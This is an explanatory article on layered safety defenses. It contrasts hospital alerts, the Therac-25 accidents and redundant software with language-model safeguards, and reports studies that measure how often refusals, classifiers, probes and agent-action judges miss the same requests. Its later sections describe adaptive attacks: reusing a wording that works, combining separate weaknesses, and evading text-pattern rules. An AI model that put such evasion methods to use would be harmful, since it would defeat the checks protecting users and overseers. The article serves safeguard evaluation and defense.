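Automating a check removes the risk that the checker will slack off, but people still have to act on the warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software can warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an excessive dose. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the study.

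Overriding an alert is often the right decision, because many alerts concern risks that the doctor has already considered or that don't apply to the patient. But people who see too many pointless warnings can start to dismiss the important ones too, a problem called alert fatigue. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a study of antibiotic prescriptions for which staff had overridden an alert. The overridden alerts were associated with dosing errors, and in many cases overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. The researchers used the findings to remove some useless alerts.

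Barcode scanning is a stronger layer. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software compares both with the order. In 2010, Eric Poon and colleagues reported on more than 14,000 doses they observed as a Boston hospital introduced the system. Errors other than timing errors occurred with 11.5% of doses on units without scanning and 6.8% on units with it. Errors that could have harmed a patient fell by about half.

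Those benefits depend on nurses scanning the right things at the right moment. Ross Koppel and colleagues studied barcode systems at five hospitals in 2008. They observed and interviewed staff, examined computer logs, and identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. Most of the causes were ordinary problems such as smudged barcodes, dead batteries and drugs that arrived without a code. The software recorded a scan from a doorframe the same way as a scan from a wrist, so its records looked reassuring even when nurses had not scanned the wristband.

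Even a scan done properly can confirm a mistake. At the University of California, San Francisco in 2013, a nurse had an order to give a 16-year-old 39 antibiotic pills, when the correct dose was one (UCSF, 2015). The doctor had entered a dose per kilogram of body weight instead of a total dose, and both the doctor and a pharmacist had dismissed the software's warnings. The nurse thought the number seemed high but decided not to bother the busy head nurse (GBH, *When technology and patient care collide*, 2016). She scanned the first pill, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39. The patient swallowed all the pills, had a seizure, and survived.

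The barcode check worked as designed. It compares the drug with the order, so it can detect when a nurse picks up the wrong pill but not when a doctor orders the wrong dose. In this case it may have made things worse, because its confirmation reassured the only person who had noticed a problem.

### The Therac-25

Organizations sometimes remove a layer because another seems good enough. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died of their injuries. Leveson, who later criticized the Swiss cheese model, investigated the accidents with Clark Turner, and their 1993 account remains the standard one.

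The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into position. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received it directly. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the machine's settings.

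The manufacturer had reasons for confidence, since some of the software came from earlier machines that had treated patients for years without a known overdose. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without a convincing basis.

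In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. Because of a software flaw, a correction made within about eight seconds did not reach every part of the machine. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain. Operators were used to frequent, mostly harmless stops with cryptic messages, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who was supposed to receive about 180 rads, may have received more than 16,000. A second patient at the clinic suffered the same accident three weeks later, and both patients died.

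After these accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same flaw in the Therac-20's software. Students who typed in unusual settings had been triggering it and blowing fuses. The hardware had stopped the beam each time, so no one was hurt and no one had reason to suspect the software.

The good record that encouraged the company to rely on the software was therefore partly due to the hardware. While both layers were in place, a history without overdoses was evidence about the pair but weak evidence about either one alone. Similarly, the full pipeline hid the weakened refusals of the early GPT-6.2 Astra until SecureBio tested the model without the biological classifiers. A developer who relaxed refusal training or dropped a classifier because the complete pipeline had a clean record would be repeating the Therac-25 mistake.

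### From accidents to attacks

Some problems with hospital safety layers are specific to humans. A classifier applies the same threshold at the end of a night shift and doesn't defer to senior colleagues. Users also can't override a block by pressing a key, although the human reviewers who investigate flagged accounts could suffer from alert fatigue.

Other problems carry over more directly. Priming can affect models as well as nurses. When guard models rated harmful replies as harmless because they opened with a refusal phrase, the first layer's apparent verdict influenced the second layer's, much as in a primed double-check. The 39-pill overdose also has a counterpart. An output classifier that receives only a reply about "food flavorings" can apply its policy correctly and still pass instructions for a weapon, because the error is in what it receives. Language model safeguards can also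 have latent conditions, for instance when developers build two layers from the same training data.

Counting layers, signatures or scans is a poor way to estimate protection, as the Sydney hospital double-checks showed. An evaluator has to test all the layers on the same cases and measure how often each fails alone and how often they fail together.

But even good measurements of this kind are less informative when someone is deliberately trying to get past the defenses. Perneger notes that the Swiss cheese model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. Reason included sabotage among the unsafe acts he classified elsewhere, but the holes in his model line up by chance and soon move apart. No one on the Nottingham ward was looking for a way to get vincristine into a patient's spine, but someone attacking a language model can change a request, see whether the model refuses it or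 a classifier blocks it, and try again.

If a pipeline lets through one in 10,000 differently worded versions of a harmful request, requests with random wording would succeed about once in every 10,000 attempts. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it immediately and share it with others, and the safeguards may fail against that wording close to 100% of the time. The holes in a language model's safeguards also move less than those in a hospital's. A model's replies vary somewhat between attempts, but its weights and those of its classifiers stay the same until the developer changes them.

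An attacker's search for a way past the defenses gives the developer one advantage that a hospital lacks. The attacker may fail hundreds of times before succeeding, and those failures can draw attention to the account, whereas a nurse about to make a rare mistake has usually given no warning. This helps less if the attacker can experiment where the developer can't see, such as on an open model with similar weaknesses, or spread the attempts over many accounts.

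## How much protection is lost when two layers fail together?

In the simulated double-checks, pairs of nurses caught 78% of the errors, but would have caught 89% if their misses had been independent. Two layers of language model safety can fall short in the same way, by an amount that depends on each layer's miss rate and the correlation between their misses.

### A formula for joint misses

Suppose testers run the same harmful requests past two layers. Layer 1 misses a share p₁ of them and layer 2 misses a share p₂. If the misses are independent, both layers miss a share p₁ × p₂. The correlation φ measures how far the true joint miss rate departs from that product, relative to how much each layer's results vary. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

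φ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Solving for the joint miss rate gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to language model safeguards. It is exact for any two layers that judge the same requests. If layer 1 misses 10% and layer 2 misses 5%, the square root is about 0.065, and the results are as follows:

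| φ | Requests both layers miss | Layer 2's miss rate on requests that layer 1 missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 50% |

At a φ of 0.3, the two layers miss together five times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Layer 2 is still well worth having, since it cuts the overall miss rate from 10% to 2.5%.

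The table stops at 0.69 because that is the highest φ these two layers can have. Layer 2 misses only 5% of requests, so at most 5% can get past both layers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of safeguards on AI agents' actions, therefore reports φ alongside the highest value that each pair's miss rates allow. Without that maximum, a φ of 0.69 looks like partial overlap, even though layer 1 misses everything that layer 2 misses.

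Correlated errors reduce protection, but they also reduce false refusals, because either layer can cause a false refusal by itself. Two layers that each block 1% of harmless requests block almost 2% between them if they err independently, but only 1% if they always block the same ones.

### Why hard requests are enough

Two layers can miss the same requests because some requests are hard for both, even if the layers share no flaw, developer or training data.

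Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard to catch. Each layer misses 1% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones, and within each group the two layers miss independently.

each layer's miss rate = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 5.9%

joint miss rate predicted by independence = 0.059² ≈ 0.35%

actual joint miss rate = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.50² ≈ 2.5%

Both layers miss the same request about seven times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.39 across all requests, although it is zero among the easy requests and zero among the hard ones. The overall correlation arises because a miss by layer 1 is evidence that the request is hard. Only 10% of all requests are hard, compared with 85% of those that layer 1 misses. Layer 2 therefore misses about 43% of the requests that layer 1 has missed.

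Nearly all the requests that both layers miss are hard ones. If a developer trained both layers until they never missed an easy request, each layer's miss rate would fall from 5.9% to 5.0%, but the joint miss rate would fall only from 2.51% to 2.50%.

The general result comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the finished programs vote on each output. Its supporters hoped that teams working apart would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this hope was misplaced even if the teams work in perfect isolation. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. For two programs picked at random,

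joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Low failure rates therefore don't imply independence. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case with difficulties they considered realistic, in which a single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a vote among five would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With varying difficulty, the vote cut the rate by a factor of about 100, and it took 17 programs to match the reliability of five independent ones.

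### Layers that find different requests hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in much the same way, so that what is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or tests. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty for each input:

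joint failure rate = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other. Suppose again that each layer misses 1% of most requests and 50% of a hard tenth, but that the two hard tenths don't overlap. Each layer still misses 5.9% of requests overall, but only about 0.11% of requests get past both. That is about a third of the rate for independent layers and less than a twentieth of the rate when the hard tenth is the same for both.

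A second layer's own accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its value. If layer 1 misses 5.9% of requests as before, adding a second layer that misses 30% of easy and hard requests alike leaves 1.8% missed by both. A second layer that misses only 5.9%, but whose misses are concentrated in the same hard tenth of requests as layer 1's, leaves 2.5%. The advantage of spreading misses evenly has limits, since an evenly spread miss rate of 60% would leave 3.5%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that choosing between a better layer and a more different one takes detailed knowledge that developers rarely have.

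They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. Littlewood and Miller had found one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the 2001 review calls the experiment "rather a contrived one". Separation also has drawbacks. Airbus used deliberately different programs for flight control on the A320, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the programs different would have restricted communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

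These models describe averages over all the programs or layers that developers might have built. A particular pair could do better or worse than average, so developers have to test the pair they have.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is from 1986. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students, a mix of graduates and final-year undergraduates, not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with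 those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

In some pairs, one program failed on every input where the other failed. In a million tests, one program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times and one from the University of California, Irvine failed 936 times. The Irvine program's failures included all 323 of the Virginia program's, so it would have added no protection as a backup. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input. Despite the complete overlap, φ for this pair is only about 0.59 because their failure rates differ.

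The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Several students forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. The students named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at UCLA had developed N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a small classroom exercise with casual methods and too little testing, and that UCLA's more rigorous process had produced almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure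 rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent, and different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on, also rejected independence.

The reply is convincing that the failures were not independent, which was all Knight and Leveson claimed to have shown. All of these experiments used students and small programs, so we can't tell from them how strong the correlation would be elsewhere. Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Taking a majority vote among groups of three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, though it would have fallen to roughly 0.0001% if the failures had been independent.

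### The beta factor

Engineers who design alarms, valves and shutdown systems have long had to allow for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components, such as a blocked pipe that feeds two pressure sensors. The usual tool is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define it as the share of a component's failures that are common-cause failures:

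β = rate of common-cause failures / rate of all failures

For two identical components that each fail with a small probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

If p is 1% and β is 10%, the probability that both components fail is about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the β × p term. A third identical component would only reduce it to about 0.10%, because in this model a common cause disables every component at once.

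When two layers have the same low miss rate, β and φ are nearly equal. The beta factor is easier to interpret, but it fits less well when the layers' miss rates differ widely, as they often do for a model and its classifier.

Engineers often estimate β with a checklist instead of measuring it. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training, and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary. The example in which a tenth of requests are hard corresponds to a β of about 40%, although the two layers have no common cause in the engineer's sense and are linked only because the same requests are hard for both. A checklist of shared parts could miss this dependence.

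### Which replies the classifier has to judge

An output classifier can only prevent harm when the model has written something harmful. The most useful measure of the classifier is therefore its conditional miss rate, the share of the guarded model's own harmful replies that it fails to block:

joint miss rate = share of requests the model answers harmfully × classifier's conditional miss rate

A general benchmark measures the classifier's miss rate across all harmful answers, including answers to requests that the guarded model would refuse. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful requests, has a helpful-only model answer all of them, and finds that the classifier misses 50 of the answers, or 5%. The guarded model would refuse 900 of these requests and answer the other 100. If 25 of the classifier's 50 misses are among those 100, the conditional miss rate is 25% and the pipeline lets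 through 25 harmful answers.

The other 25 misses do no harm, because the model refuses those requests. If the developer retrained the classifier to catch exactly those, its benchmark miss rate would halve, but the pipeline would be no safer. Yang observed a similar result with a filter for agents' actions. Extra rules cut the filter's own miss rate by a fifth but stopped none of the actions that a set of three AI judges had let through.

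The benchmark figure would be correct if the guarded model refused nothing, which is nearly the case after a customer fine-tunes its refusals away. The classifier would then miss 50 harmful answers out of 1,000, compared with 25 out of 100 before. Its conditional miss rate would fall from 25% to 5%, even though twice as many harmful answers would get through. A developer therefore has to measure the conditional rate again whenever the model's refusals change, and report it together with the share of requests that the model answers.

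In Anthropic's 2025 automated test, classifiers stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that got past the model, so their conditional miss rate was about 5%. That figure applies to the jailbreaks and the version of Claude used in the test.

Measuring a very low joint miss rate takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a rate below one in 10,000 requires ten times as many. Testing each layer separately and multiplying their miss rates takes far fewer tests, but assumes the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

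### When an attacker chooses the requests

All of these rates are averages over a mix of requests, so a different mix changes them even if the layers stay the same. If one request in 100 were hard instead of one in 10, φ in the earlier example would fall from 0.39 to 0.16.

An attacker can send nothing but hard requests. Both layers then miss 25% of them (0.5 × 0.5), ten times the average joint rate, although φ among these requests is zero. The lack of correlation is no comfort, because each layer is already failing half the time. If attempts are independent, the attacker's prospects depend on which requests each layer finds hard:

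| Hard requests | Average joint miss rate | Joint miss rate on the attacker's best group | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tenth for both layers | 2.5% | 25% | 94% |
| A different tenth for each layer | 0.11% | 0.5% | 5% |

Layers with different weaknesses still help a great deal against this attacker, who can only choose among existing requests, but a more capable attacker can write new ones. One layer might be weak against a certain kind of pretext and the other against a certain kind of disguise, with no request in the developer's test set using both. The measured correlation between the layers' failures would then be slightly negative. If the attacker combined the two and each weakness remained as serious as before, both layers would miss 25% of such requests, and the developer would have had no sign of this in the test results.

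Yang similarly warns about results collected without an adaptive attacker, because two layers that fail almost independently on a fixed set of cases may still offer little protection against an attack aimed at whatever both miss.

Attacking each layer separately doesn't show how much protection the two provide together either. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker might get the same harmful information past each layer with a different prompt, even though the other layer would have caught that prompt. To beat the pipeline, the attacker needs one prompt that gets past both, and changes that help it past one layer may make the other more likely to catch it. Such prompts could be much rarer than separate tests suggest, or easy to find once someone searches for them. A developer can only find out by having people attack the assembled pipeline.

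## Do safeguards miss the same requests when this is measured?

Alotaibi and Ahmed applied the joint-miss formula to a real stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that resists attacks poorly. They attacked each safeguard separately and then the whole stack. They chose Vicuna-7B because a model that resists nearly everything would produce too few failures to compare. They then repeated the work on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, which refuses far more readily.

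The test set contained 100 behaviors, meaning harmful tasks that an attacker can ask for in many different ways, and 100 matching harmless prompts. For each behavior, an automated search adapted to the safeguard it faced and tried a median of 720 prompts. The researchers ran each search three times. On Vicuna, the results were as follows:

| Safeguard | How it works | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
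|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vicuna alone | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | A separate 8-billion-parameter model classifies the prompt and the reply | 3% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies | 65% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts that the model finds improbable as text | 72% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the network | 73% | 26% |
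| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for odd strings without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the network | 75% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 39% |

Only the guard model made a large difference, and how well it worked depended on the attacker. When another language model rewrote the requests, 19% of attacks got past the guard, even though this attacker tried only about 24 prompts per behavior.

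"Failing together" can mean several things here, so Alotaibi and Ahmed measured three separately:

- whether an attacker can get the same behaviors past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each
- whether two safeguards miss the same prompt
- how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds

### The same behaviors

The six safeguards other than the guard model form fifteen pairs. Across the 100 behaviors, φ for these pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a serious shared weakness.

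But the researchers also attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguards at all. The average φ between those runs was 0.620, because the search succeeded on the same easy behaviors and failed on the same hard ones each time. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore score about 0.620, so a pair's φ has to exceed that level to be evidence of a shared weakness.

Five of the fifteen pairs exceeded the baseline, but by 0.026 at most. That is well within the noise, since the three baseline values ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The second attacker produced the same result against a lower baseline of 0.296.

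The safeguards still aren't independent, because a φ of 0.6 is well above zero. The test is also not very demanding, because five of the six safeguards left Vicuna about as vulnerable as before. Comparing two of those five is much like comparing two attacks on an unprotected model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then estimated how much of the correlation came from differences in difficulty. When they controlled for how often each behavior had succeeded against Vicuna alone, the average φ for the fifteen pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The same adjustment on Llama-2 lowered it 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187.

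The Llama-2 figures are less reliable because the search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviors, so a few behaviors can change φ considerably. The three baseline values ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Difficulty clearly matters, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts, but how much of the correlation it explains depends on the model under attack.

Pairs that include the guard model had a φ between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values offer little reassurance because they could hardly have been higher. If one safeguard fails 3% of the time and another 74%, φ can't get much above 0.10 even if the second fails every time the first does. The researchers acknowledge that the method is least informative about effective safeguards.

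### The same prompts

To compare the safeguards, the researchers ran each one on the same 800 prompts. These were the final results of the searches against each safeguard and against Vicuna alone.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both sets of replies were Vicuna's own. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 7 prompts, and the middle-layer probe only 30. Without the unprotected model for comparison, these would look like clear cases of correlated failure.

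The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts. The guarded system gives a harmful answer only when the guard misses a prompt that Vicuna answers harmfully, so all of its failures are also failures of Vicuna alone. Given that overlap, the failure rates of 1.4% for the guarded system and 73.5% for Vicuna alone fix the φ between their harmful answers at 0.071, whether or not the guard tends to miss the prompts that Vicuna answers. The low φ is therefore not evidence that the guard and Vicuna's own refusals are nearly independent.

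The published counts allow a better comparison. The guard let 14 prompts through, and Vicuna answered 11 of them (79%) harmfully, close to its rate of 73.5% on all 800. So whether the guard missed a prompt may have had little to do with whether Vicuna answered it harmfully. But 14 prompts are too few to tell, and the searches had generated all 800 to get harmful answers from Vicuna.

The overlap is clearer with Llama-2. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts in that experiment (64%), but the φ between harmful answers with and without the probe was still 0.965, because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed against Llama-2 anyway. The token-anomaly statistic was the better safeguard, although a developer looking only at block rates would have picked the probe. It blocked only 295 prompts, but these included many more attacks that would have worked, which lowered φ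 to 0.520.

### The whole stack

Finally, the researchers attacked all the safeguards together. They compared the result with a prediction, which was the share of behaviors that had got past every safeguard when each was tested alone.

| Stack | Successful attacks | Predicted from separate tests | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
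| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 6% | 1% | 5% |

On Vicuna, the six weaker safeguards combined did better than the best of them alone, but the improvement was less than half of what their separate test results suggested. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, but some of it may arise simply because two attacks succeed on partly different behaviors even without safeguards. Two attacks on Vicuna alone each succeed on 74% of behaviors, and with a correlation (φ) of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. The same prediction method would therefore show a drop of 7 percentage points with no safeguards added, and the gaps for the four real pairs were 7 to 9 points. The result is still a good reason not to estimate a stack's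 strength from separate tests, but it is weak evidence that these safeguards undermine one another.

The evidence that the safeguards interact is much stronger for false refusals. In testing, 60% of the harmless prompts were each refused by at least one safeguard running alone. The stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Chance in the search can't explain this gap, because harmless prompts involve no search and the gap was identical in all three runs. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its reply, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from another benchmark that tests for needless refusals.

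That would be impractical in any real product, and the target models are small and old. The attacks were also limited to single messages. More importantly for comparing the two layers, none of the seven safeguards is the model's own refusal training. Whatever refusal training the models had was part of the target in every test, so the main comparisons are between added safeguards.

### Refusals against classifier misses

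Karne's tests with reworded requests come closer to the comparison missing here. The published rates allow a rough estimate of φ between the requests that Gemma-4-31B answered and those that each guard missed. For indirectly worded requests, φ is about 0.3 with Llama Guard 3 (the maximum possible given the two miss rates is 0.44) and about 0.1 with gpt-oss-safeguard.

So one model's refusals can overlap heavily with one classifier's flags and only slightly with another's. These estimates cover only indirectly worded requests. Adding the direct and blunt versions would probably raise both values of φ, because plain wording makes both refusals and flags more likely. The estimates also may not hold for deliberate jailbreaks or for other guarded models.

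### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang studied a different kind of stack, made of gates that check each action an AI agent proposes before it runs. One gate was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models that could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labeled actions, including 560 that the gates should block.

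Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with about 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rule layer missed 13.4% by itself. The rule layer and one of these judges both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang turns such results into a count of equivalent layers, which is the number of independent layers that would let through as much as the real stack:

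equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) / log(average miss rate of one layer)

The average here is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. For the two judges, log 0.052 / log 0.105 is about 1.3, so together they gave as much protection as 1.3 independent judges. The rule layer and the judge count as just over 2 independent layers. If two layers overlap completely, the count is 1 when their miss rates are equal and somewhat higher when they aren't.

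| Stack | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.9 to 2.1 |

The table counts a referral to a person as a miss. If someone is available to handle referrals, those referrals count as catches, and the ranges for pairs become 1.2 to 1.6 and 1.8 to 2.1. This choice can change an individual judge's miss rate considerably. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate is 9.8% if referrals count as misses and 1.4% if they count as catches.

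Using judges from different companies barely helped. Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and each pairing of it with another judge was worth about 1.3 layers. A different kind of check helped much more. For each set of three of the original four judges, Yang counted how many of their missed actions one more layer would catch. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22, or 31 and 21 if referrals count as catches. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, but it caught 9 that the judges had missed, or 2 if referrals count as catches.

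The good result for rules has several limitations. Yang's formal tests could not confirm independence for any pairing of rules with a judge, mostly because too few cases got past both layers for a precise estimate. The rules' developers had also added patterns after seeing some of the test cases. On cloud-computing actions that the rules weren't written for, the rule layer missed 53%. On a set of harmful commands from another research team, every layer missed most of the cases, and the misses in rule-and-judge pairs were about midway between independent and completely overlapping.

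There was no adaptive attacker either, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. Text patterns may also be less useful for a chatbot, because a dangerous command often has a recognizable form, while an indirectly worded chemistry question may not.

### Probes and separate classifiers

An activation probe works differently from a language model judge but can respond to more than fixed patterns of text. Anthropic used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two small separate classifiers of different sizes to score about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers' jailbreak attempts, then ranked the exchanges by each detector's scores. The larger classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, even though all three detectors had learned from similar data.

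Combining the probe's score with the small classifier's also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers' scores, and used less compute. Anthropic concludes that the errors of a probe and a classifier are more independent than those of two classifiers.

The evidence for this is indirect. The rankings cover all of the exchanges, but misses are a small minority, so two detectors can rank most exchanges differently and still miss the same few. The company also tuned the weights in each combination on the exchanges it used for the results, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier. It didn't compare the probe with Claude's own refusals. The Llama-2 experiment suggests that a probe might overlap with those refusals much more than it does with a separate classifier.

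Two models can make fewer joint errors without their errors being less correlated, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) demonstrate in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 open models on true and false statements about facts and short texts, and counted how often two models accepted the same false statement. Both accepted 13.3% of the false statements when the researchers relied on the models' answers, and 9.1% when they used a probe on each model instead.

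The joint-miss formula splits each figure into the part that independent errors would produce and the part that correlation adds:

| Method | Expected if independent | Added by correlation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for answers, so the probes' errors were no more independent. Gorbett and colleagues paired probes with other probes, so they did not test whether a probe and a classifier complement each other. But their result means that the strong performance of Anthropic's combination is not, by itself, evidence that its two parts fail independently.

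### Errors that language models share

Most safety classifiers are language models, so it matters whether language models tend to make the same mistakes. Several large comparisons have found that they do, although none of them concerns safety.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. Better models may therefore not check each other more independently. But the 60% figure can't be converted into φ, because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happened.

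Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their errors had an average φ of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

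At that level of correlation, adding more judges would never raise the total above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

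Difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in Kohli's main analysis, compared with the 71% that Alotaibi and Ahmed found on Vicuna, but the two studies measured difficulty differently. Kohli used how much people disagreed about an item, while Alotaibi and Ahmed used how often attacks on the unprotected model succeeded. The items people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers' errors were used to measure difficulty and how referrals were counted. A low share may therefore reflect a poor measure of difficulty, and it doesn't prove that the layers share some other flaw.

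Choosing models from different families did little to reduce joint errors in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The joint error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made each model.

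Testing layers in pairs may not be enough when there are three or more. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that on open-ended problems in mathematics, coding and science, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied. When the same science questions were multiple choice, at least one model answered almost every one correctly, perhaps because some model will usually guess right. Requests for dangerous information are more like the open-ended problems, so a developer who measures φ only for pairs could badly underestimate how many requests get past every layer.

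## How have combined layers held up against determined attackers?

Attacking the assembled pipeline directly measures how well its layers hold up together, while correlations between layers give only indirect evidence. Developers and outside evaluators recruit red-teamers, people who attack a system to report its weaknesses, or write programs to do the same. The results are easy to misread because "broken" can mean several things.

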